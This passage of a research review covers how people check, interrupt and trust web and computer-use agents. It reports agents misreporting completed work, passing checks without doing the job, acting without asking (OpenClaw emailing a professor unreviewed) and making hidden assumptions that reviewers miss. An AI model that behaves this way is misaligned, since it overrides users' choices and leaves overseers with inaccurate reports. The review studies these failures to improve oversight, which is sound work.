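| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 1 | 4 | 5 |
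| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible. These lists were missing recipes but would look complete to anyone who didn't know how many there should be.

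The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets:

saving = 4 × (2a + y + c) − m

Here a is the price of an adult ticket, y and c are the prices for the older and younger child, and m is the cost of the annual passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too high, the saving comes out $20 too high, but the arithmetic is still correct and the total still looks sensible.

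The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

A reviewer could easily miss this assumption. The request doesn't mention residency, which visitors to the aquarium's website claim by ticking a box. If the agent doesn't tick the box, there is no action to log, so a person can read every step of the trace without learning that there was a choice. The final answer is a single dollar figure, which doesn't reveal the choice either.

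On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI consistently made the opposite assumption and treated the family as residents. Its guess apparently depended on the page's layout. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices, including guesses like this, unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard could have counted even more results as wrong.

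Stating the family's residency in the request would remove the need to guess. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) included it when reusing the children's museum question to study how people check web agents. But a user has to know that residency affects the price, and many people would learn that only from the ticket page.

Many participants in the Magentic-UI study looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only when something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Most participants found the trace long or repetitive. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 web-agent runs, which averaged 12 steps, and judged that only about three steps per run were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

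### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of a run:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to highlighted screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

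The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from runs that used GPT-4o. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed three finished tasks with each type of summary. Two of the three answers were wrong. The original trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
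| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, the difference between the flowchart and the specification could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14, Fisher's exact test). Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to spot.

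Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide. During the study, the researchers realised that this was a reasonable response to some tasks, and they counted it as correct on five of the nine. They accepted it for one of the agent's two wrong answers with the flowchart, one of the two with the specification and both with the citation summary. The rule may therefore have inflated the results for the citation summary, but it doesn't obviously favour the specification over the flowchart.

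The specification was also slow. Across right and wrong answers, people took almost nine minutes per review, though they had estimated that doing the tasks by hand would take about seven. The timings include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so ordinary reviews should be quicker. People turned to the original trace eight times with the specification, four with the flowchart and two with the citation summary. They may have caught some of the extra errors because they spent longer looking at the run.

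Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They were judging whether the agent had approached the task as they would have, which is easier than judging whether it had carried out each step correctly.

A flowchart of an agent's steps can help people notice a missing step, but it helps much less when the agent does a step badly. In one task, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three different people with children had recommended. A sensible method is to find the popular hikes, read their reviews and count the recommendations from parents. A flowchart of that method looks the same whether or not the agent counted correctly. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child.

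How much a reasonable process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too:

odds that the answer is right = odds beforehand × P(reasonable | right) ÷ P(reasonable | wrong)

Suppose an agent is right half the time, and 95 percent of its right runs and 80 percent of its wrong runs look reasonable. A run that looks reasonable then has only a 54 percent chance of being right. If only 20 percent of wrong runs looked reasonable, the chance would be 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but an agent that plans well and makes small mistakes along the way will produce many wrong runs that look reasonable.

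The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open every screenshot when a claim had several, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. Another participant pointed out that a reviewer who follows the agent's citations sees only the sources it used, and not better ones it never opened.

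### The new interface

The third study compared the standard Magentic-UI trace with a new interface that combined the most useful parts of the summaries. It showed a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of assumptions. Clicking an item took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. The runs used GPT-5, and none of the 12 participants had been in the earlier studies.

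Each person reviewed four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. They could use the browser freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes. The researchers again wrote the annotations by hand, basing them on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

| Average | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
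|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

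People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the confidence interval includes zero. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, and this is the only difference whose interval excludes zero, though barely. The intervals for caught and accepted errors seem to be calculated as if each judgment came from a different person, but everyone judged two wrong answers with each interface, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

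The paper doesn't report how many right and wrong answers people accepted, but its averages make it possible to reconstruct the counts. With each interface, people made 48 judgments, 24 on wrong answers and 24 on right ones. For the standard trace, let w be the number of wrong answers they accepted and r the number of right answers they rejected. The exact accuracy, 72.92 percent, is 35 out of 48, so w + r = 13. The average confidence for each kind of judgment also has to add up to the overall average:

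[3.54(24 − w) + 3.64w + 1.50r + 5.05(24 − r)] ÷ 48 = 4.17

This works if w is 11 and r is 2. Using 12 and 1 instead gives 4.25, and using 10 and 3 gives 4.09. Counts of 11 and 2 also reproduce the average time of 233 seconds. For the new interface, the paper reports no averages for rejected right answers, which implies there were none. If so, its accuracy of 37 out of 48 means people accepted 11 wrong answers, and these counts reproduce its averages too.

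| Reconstructed from the published averages | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Over-reliance was therefore 46 percent with both interfaces, and the new one did not help people catch more errors in total. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people would otherwise have rejected. With so few judgments, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in catching errors.

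The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people rated their confidence at 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a low rating could have prompted a second look. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, and confidence no longer helped identify errors. The size of this change is very uncertain because people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface.

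Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. One participant concluded that the results were correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Another distrusted the marks because they made the agent seem completely certain.

People often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions are particularly hard to find this way. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The agent named only Susan Wagner, and a reviewer could confirm everything about her without noticing that Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar were missing.

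The study may understate how much a better display can help. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the interfaces, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. However, a working product would need to generate the requirements and annotations automatically, and would probably make mistakes that the researchers' handmade versions did not.

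### Easier checking and better checking

*HANSEL* (June 2026) produced a similar result with a different display. It shows live versions of the web pages the agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the important text highlighted. In one run, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could see the wrong location and correct it on the same page.

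Fourteen people recruited through a university reviewed eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. They used HANSEL for four runs and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the full trace. Participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, not just recognise an error.

People who succeeded took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with source links. Confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with source links. Both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy was 82 percent with HANSEL and 75 percent with source links, but that difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the correct answer 68 percent of the time with HANSEL (19 of 28) and 61 percent with source links (17 of 28). Zhang and colleagues also saw some people accept the answer after checking only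 that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

A third display did help people catch errors. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed each finished run as a graph of connected steps, and people could click on a step to see its inputs and outputs. The 20 participants, all regular users of agents, recognised that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The agent worked mainly with files, messages and spreadsheets, so the result may not apply to agents that click through websites.

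| Error in the run | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books did not get their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews went into the spreadsheet with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

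The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. For example, participants could see that two branches led to spreadsheets when there should have been three. The graph helped little with the fictional place, because the agent had taken the right steps but misjudged a fact. The flowchart in the Magentic-UI study summarised different tasks with different errors, so the two results can't show which kind of diagram works better.

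Every run that Wu and colleagues showed people contained an error, so anyone who became more suspicious would have scored better. We can't tell from the study whether the graph would also have led people to reject correct work. This makes the results harder to compare with those of the two other experiments, where half the answers were right.

Accuracy also varied with how participants checked the agent's work. Those who only looked at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for instance by setting the original request beside the result, did so in 17 of 23. Some of them may have compared sources because they already suspected a problem, so the comparison may not fully explain the difference.

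Checking an agent's work helps only if the check can reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of coding agents, 36 participants resolved only 28 of 71 defects that the automatic tests had missed. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35. Participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, checking the arithmetic in the aquarium task would not reveal a wrong youth price.

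### When the right answer changes

All these experiments needed a fixed standard for what counted as correct. In the first Magentic-UI study, where people were freer to direct the agent, that standard often changed. Five participants changed their goals after seeing some of the results, for example by adding food to the order after seeing the menu. Another asked the agent to compare several vendors instead when a restaurant's website caused problems. The researchers adjusted their scoring to match these changes.

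The aquarium question had several reasonable answers even if the user didn't change their mind, because ticket prices varied by day. Three participants noticed this, and each wanted a different calculation. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Suppose a family's tickets cost $100 on the cheapest days and $130 at weekends, and its annual passes cost $250. Over four visits, the passes save $150 on the cheapest days and $270 at weekends. An answer of $150 is right for a family that goes on the cheapest days but wrong for one that goes at weekends, and users can't tell which applies by checking the agent's trace.

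People also differed in how much error they would tolerate. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". A strict count would record this as over-reliance, just as if the participant had believed the list was complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues classed such results as acceptable, which is why the recipe task has a middle column.

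A requirements checklist is harder to use when people change their criteria. If the agent writes the list at the start, it may later tick off requirements the person has dropped and miss ones that matter now. Three participants in the controlled study disagreed with the assumptions on the screen and would have changed them for their own use. Others wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the changes. In the first study, four people asked to go back to the step where a run had gone wrong, correct it and continue from there.

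Because people's criteria are subjective and change along the way, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect reviewing to remain important even as the models improve.

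## When should the agent stop and ask?

An agent should stop and ask when the user knows something it can't find out itself, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. The methods researchers have tested for spotting those moments miss many of them and produce needless questions.

Asking too rarely lets errors through. Asking too often wears out people's attention, as with the Anthropic testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. A single request is worth making when

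q × h × L > c

where q is the chance that the next action is wrong, h is the chance that the person notices when asked, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that $60 museum tickets are for the wrong day, and users would notice half the time. The request then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $60 = $1.50 on average, which is probably worth ten seconds of someone's time. If users approve everything unread, h is zero and the request is worthless however much money is at stake.

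*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of interruptions, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time the person takes to answer, and for each period in which the task stays unfinished. An agent that asks a question while its user is in a meeting mostly delays the task.

### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent could learn when to ask from the moments when people have interrupted agents. Models have been trained on CowCorpus sessions to predict at each step whether the person would step in. Each model receives the actions so far, a screenshot and a text outline of the page, and outputs "yes" or "no". An agent could pause whenever the output is "yes".

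Accuracy is a poor way to judge a model that predicts when people will step in. People stepped in at only about 15 percent of the test steps, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 85 percent of the time. The Perfect Timing Score is therefore used alongside accuracy. It rewards an alarm at the step where the person stepped in and deducts credit for early false alarms. A parameter, α, sets the size of the penalty.

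Suppose a task has eight steps and the user takes over at step 6. For illustration, assume each false alarm before step 6 halves the credit.

| Steps at which the model predicts an intervention | Steps predicted correctly | Timing credit under the illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Step 6 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Steps 4 and 6 | 7 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Every step | 1 of 8 | 0.03 |

The model that never predicts an intervention is as accurate as the one that predicts one at steps 4 and 6, but only the second would have paused at the right moment, step 6. Penalizing early alarms makes sense because each one interrupts the person unnecessarily and may leave them less attentive at step 6.

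The researchers also report F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that were right, with recall, the share of interventions the model foresaw:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | Step accuracy | F1 on interventions | Perfect Timing Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict one | 14.7% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
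| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B before training on CowCorpus | 23.9% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 27B after training on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best trained model was exactly as accurate as one that never predicts an intervention. Its precision was 50 percent and its recall 21.6 percent, which means that over 251 test steps it predicted 16 interventions and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. Eight of its predictions were right and eight were wrong, so their effects on accuracy canceled out. The model is still more useful than one that never predicts an intervention, but an agent relying on it would miss most of the points where people stepped in. Its timing was also barely better than that of Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not trained on CowCorpus.

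The reported improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent is in percentage points of step accuracy, and it compares the trained models with weak untrained versions of themselves. Gemma rose from 23.9 to 85.3 percent. Before training, it predicted an intervention at nearly nine steps in ten, so it gained mostly by predicting interventions less often. Replacing the untrained model with a rule that never asks would have raised accuracy by the same amount.

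In ordinary use, more of the alarms would probably be false, because the researchers left out the hands-off users, who never stepped in and may have made up about half the participants. If including those users' steps had doubled the size of the test and the model had raised false alarms at the same rate, only about a third of its alarms would have been right.

Because CowCorpus records only the interventions people made, a model trained on it also learns not to flag errors that nobody noticed. To catch those errors, it would need training examples in which someone had independently checked the agent's work.

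### PlowPilot's better ratings

The researchers put their prediction models into a working agent called PlowPilot, which operates the browser just as CowPilot did. PlowPilot asks only when the model predicts that the person will intervene, whereas CowPilot gave people a few seconds to object before every action.

Users rated PlowPilot 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier users had rated CowPilot. The first version of the paper reported a 26.5 percent increase, based on ratings from four of the original 20 participants, who came back for a second round. The 36.8 percent figure comes from 16 raters, 12 of them new.

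This is weak evidence that the predictions helped. The new raters were different people from those who had rated CowPilot, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two systems. The four who came back already had practice with a similar agent, and people who disliked it may have been less willing to return.

PlowPilot also removed the wait before each action, which could have pleased people even if its questions came at random. The returning participants rated it 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. That isn't surprising, because its underlying model had predicted only about a fifth of interventions in testing, and a model that predicts so few seldom interrupts. To find out whether the timing of its questions mattered, researchers would need to compare PlowPilot with an agent that asked equally often at random moments, and measure uncaught errors as well as ratings.

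### Placing checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues place checks where they expect the checks to save the most time, rather than trying to predict people's behaviour. In a preliminary study, they watched eight people use three agents available in 2025, and seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. After a failed run, people usually searched step by step from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

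The researchers turned this routine into a formula. If the agent takes n steps after the last check, the expected time from there is

t_confirm + Σₘ P(m) × [m × t_diagnose + t_correct + (n − m + 1) × t_redo] + time for the rest of the task

Here m is the first wrong step, and the sum runs from 1 to n. The four times are for confirming the result, inspecting one step, explaining the correction and redoing one step. If every step has the same chance p of being right, P(m) = pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest total time.

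One shopping task has eight steps, each with an 87.5 percent chance of being right, so only about a third of runs would be free of errors. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If the only error is at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check saves only some searching for the error.

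Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent with planted errors and a fixed speed. Participants supervised the agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with checks chosen by the formula and once with a check only at the end.

| | Effect of intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 229 seconds, down from 265 (13.5% less) |
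| Time when the error came early | About 29% less |
| Time when the error came in the middle | About 2% less |
| Time when the error came late | 4.5% more |
| Preference | 39 of 48 people preferred them |

Intermediate checks save more on average when the agent fails more often. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, a higher share than the roughly two thirds implied by the accuracy rates in the formula. If an agent got 99 percent of steps right, 92 percent of eight-step runs would need no correction, and most intermediate checks would only take up time.

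Most of the time saved was agent execution time, which made up 78 percent of the total. People spent more time confirming with intermediate checks than without them. The formula doesn't account for interrupting a person's other work, so it may recommend too many checks for someone who is running the agent in the background.

Checks placed to save time may be in the wrong places to prevent harm, because the formula treats a wrong payment like any other step the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They did not compare their method with approving every step, so the 81 percent preference for it is only relative to checking at the end.

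### Choices that belong to the user

An agent can make a choice that the user would have liked to make, even if the choice is neither wrong nor dangerous. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Morae* with blind and low-vision people, who can't easily tell which options on the screen an agent has passed over. Four people used a web agent for a week and made 576 requests that it could in principle carry out. The agent reported finishing 484, but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, it went ahead even though the request left out something important or several options fitted it equally well.

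Someone who doesn't know there is a choice has no reason to interrupt, so the agent has to ask. For example, someone asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. When researchers discussed such cases with participants, the participants had been unaware of the alternatives 95 percent of the time, though the figure is rough because the interviews covered only a few tasks per person. One participant said, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price."

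Morae, the researchers' own agent, runs on GPT-4o and checks at every step whether to pause for the user. It first takes any actions needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the drinks by price. It then generates and answers questions that test for ambiguity, such as whether more than one product fits the request. If it finds an ambiguity and has enough information for the user to decide, it pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. If the information is incomplete, it looks further before asking.

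The researchers tested the rule on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step.

| | Pauses that were correct | Needed pauses it made | Success when a pause was needed | Success when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask when unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| Ambiguity check at every step, without planning ahead | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
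| OpenAI's Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 44.8% |

A model that was simply told to ask when something was unclear missed four out of five necessary pauses. A model that checked at every step found far more, but two thirds of its pauses were mistaken, often because it asked before it had found the options. Morae found the most, but four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or badly timed, and it did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no question. Its designers had also developed the rule on other tasks from the same four people, so it might do less well with other people.

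Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the simpler agent on which Morae was based. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences and completed 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.0 choices and 3.9 tasks with Operator. All ten preferred Morae, although a task took 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator.

The pauses alone don't explain Morae's advantage over Operator. Morae also played sounds as it worked and confirmed the results, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser that a screen reader couldn't read. People spent some of the extra 42 seconds with Morae making decisions that Operator had made for them, so the delay seems less wasteful than a needless approval.

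### Asking simulated users for help

Magentic-UI is designed to ask less readily. Its lead agent can ask the user to clarify a request, but it is instructed to do its best with the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording through informal testing because they had no record of the right moments to interrupt.

They tested the rule with language models playing the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o. The simulated user was either o4-mini, a stronger model, or GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan for each question. It could comment on Magentic-UI's plan as well as answer requests for help.

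| | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| Stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with a solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

These results are weaker evidence for asking than they appear. The user with the solution plan helped the agent answer about 35 more questions correctly, but the agent asked for help on only about 16. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, more than half the gain would have come from something else. Some of it probably came from comments on the plan. The simulated user also supplied the final answer on 18 percent of questions, when Magentic-UI had produced none.

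Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in without being asked. But real people may also be away, misunderstand the question or give bad advice, and few have a written solution at hand.

Newer models still ask questions of very uneven quality. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service and shopping tasks. The agents used software tools and did not control a screen, and language models again played the users. Each question cost the simulated user

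1 + reading effort + avoidability

where the last two run from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Asking customers to confirm the only order they have placed is avoidable. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement is not.

With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.8 per session. Limits of one to three questions cut the total cost by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the task score. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by a further 13 percent, with little loss in score. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

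People took part in this study only as judges of the conversations. When two conversations had the same number of questions and the judges thought one demanded more effort, their choice matched the formula's result 75 percent of the time. This supports the formula as a measure of effort, but it is little evidence of how a busy person would react to repeated questions.

### Fewer approvals, more questions

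Users of Magentic-UI wanted different amounts of approval and clarification. Of the 12 people who tried it with three errands running at once, six thought the agent didn't need permission to add items to a cart, because they saw little risk in it. Four specifically wanted to approve payments. Three were annoyed at having to approve changes to the plan that they had just requested.

Five of the 12, however, wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. One thought an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the user's budget and whether they were vegan. Two would rather answer several questions at once than be interrupted repeatedly during the run.

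Removing the approval for the cart makes sense because taking an item out again is easy, but it makes the payment request more important.

In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind users of desktop agents similarly wanted an agent to confirm its assumptions and ask before any important click. But when they got stuck partway through a task they were doing themselves, some wanted the agent only to explain where they were and what they could do next, and to leave the clicking to them.

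## How does trust change after the agent makes a mistake?

People who keep using an agent after a mistake mostly seem to tighten their control over the kind of action that went wrong but still trust it with other work. The evidence for this is limited. No published experiment appears to measure trust in a browsing or computer-use agent before and after a known mistake, and no study appears to follow such an agent's users for weeks.

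If an agent buys museum tickets for the wrong Saturday, one user might trust it less with everything, including looking up opening hours. Another might still let it look things up but insist on approving dates and payments, and a third might stop using the agent and buy tickets by hand. All three might give low ratings on a single question about trust, even though they would handle the next errand very differently.

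### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of a mistake, researchers would need two groups, one whose agent makes a planted error and one whose agent doesn't:

effect of the mistake = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀)

The effect of the error on trust is (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀), where B is average trust before the task, A is average trust after it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the groups with and without the error. Suppose trust falls from 5.5 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale in the group with the error, but rises from 5.5 to 5.8 in the other group as people get used to the agent. The effect is then −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3 points, larger than the one-point drop in the error group alone. The researchers would also have to record who noticed the error, since an unnoticed error can't lower anyone's trust.

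Existing studies of agents don't show how trust changes after a mistake. *DoubleAgents* (2025) measured trust three times, but in only 10 people over two consecutive days and without a planted mistake. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a study in which people rate their trust at several points in a simulated week while an agent keeps acting without the approval it needs. The agent's results are always correct, so the study doesn't measure how errors affect trust. The live-web experiment with 48 people compared trust between supervision strategies, not before and after a mistake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical everyday tasks and calls for longitudinal studies of whether people keep the same limits on AI after it fails.

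*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust in a robot at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure and after an apology. Trust rose quickly after the success and fell sharply after the failure. But people may not notice when a web agent picks the wrong date, while a robot's failure in front of them is hard to miss.

Chatbot users report milder reactions. When *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked how false answers had affected people's trust, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant loss. These answers rely on memory, and some of the people who reported a significant loss had probably never heard of the problem until they saw an example in the survey. A chatbot's false answer also does no damage until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent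 may already have spent the user's money.

### When the agent sends the email without asking

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that trust depends on the task. The researchers watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. Each did five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account, and gave seven ratings after each task.

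| Average rating (1–5) | 1. Find a deadline in files | 2. Draft and send an email | 3. Compare internships | 4. Plan a schedule | 5. Check a submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Supervision required | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Knew what the agent would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
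| Wanted the agent to ask first | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Wanted to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

In the email task, this version of OpenClaw sent the message to a professor without showing it to the student first. Students trusted the agent significantly less on this task than on three of the other four, all but the schedule task, and they wanted it to ask for approval significantly more than on any of the other four. All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

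Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student called it risky to let OpenClaw send an unchecked email, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". The reaction also appeared on a smaller scale in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

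The task was to have the agent draft and send the email, so sending it was authorised in the ordinary sense. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. These students did not think that asking the agent to send an email meant approving its wording. Someone who asks an agent to buy two museum tickets may likewise expect to see the date before it pays.

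The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. A small shortfall in quality did not seem to matter, since students trusted the agent with the schedule, which had the next lowest rating (4.30), about as much as with the file search. But the email's shortfall was larger, and the study can't separate its effect on trust from that of the missing preview.

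Trust fell from 3.90 on the file search to 3.10 on the next task, the email, then rose to 3.95 on the internship comparison that followed. The wish for approval rose from 2.85 to 4.65 and then fell to 2.50. This suggests that the email didn't damage the students' trust in the agent generally, since some of the damage should have shown in the very next rating. But the internship comparison involved only advice, and the students rated the agent's work on each task, not the agent as a whole. They might have been much warier of a second email.

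The researchers think the students reacted this way because the email could not be taken back and was visible to someone else. They argue that high stakes alone did not cause the reaction, because the submission check had the highest stakes and trust was normal in that task. But there the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The comparison shows that students treat advice differently from action, but it doesn't show which feature of the action bothered them.

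After the session, none of the 20 students ruled out using OpenClaw. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Their most common request was better previews (15 students), followed by stronger confirmation prompts and better security guarantees (13 each).

### Which failures put people off delegating?

*Babysitting AI Agents* sorts users' complaints about AI agents into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. The taxonomy is called MANDATE, after the groups' names. The researchers built it from 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of those posts.

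| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Reporting an action that never happened | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Making a consequential change without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | Flattering the user or sounding too certain | 6.8% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% |
| Adherence failure | Departing from an approved plan | 26.8% |
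| Termination and resource failure | Running on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing private data | 2.5% |

These percentages are based on what people chose to post, mostly in coding communities, so they don't measure how common each failure is. The researchers later asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, and the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the one from Reddit.

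The 73 users took part in July and August 2026. Each read scenarios for five kinds of failure. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again. That gave 365 sets of ratings, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure.

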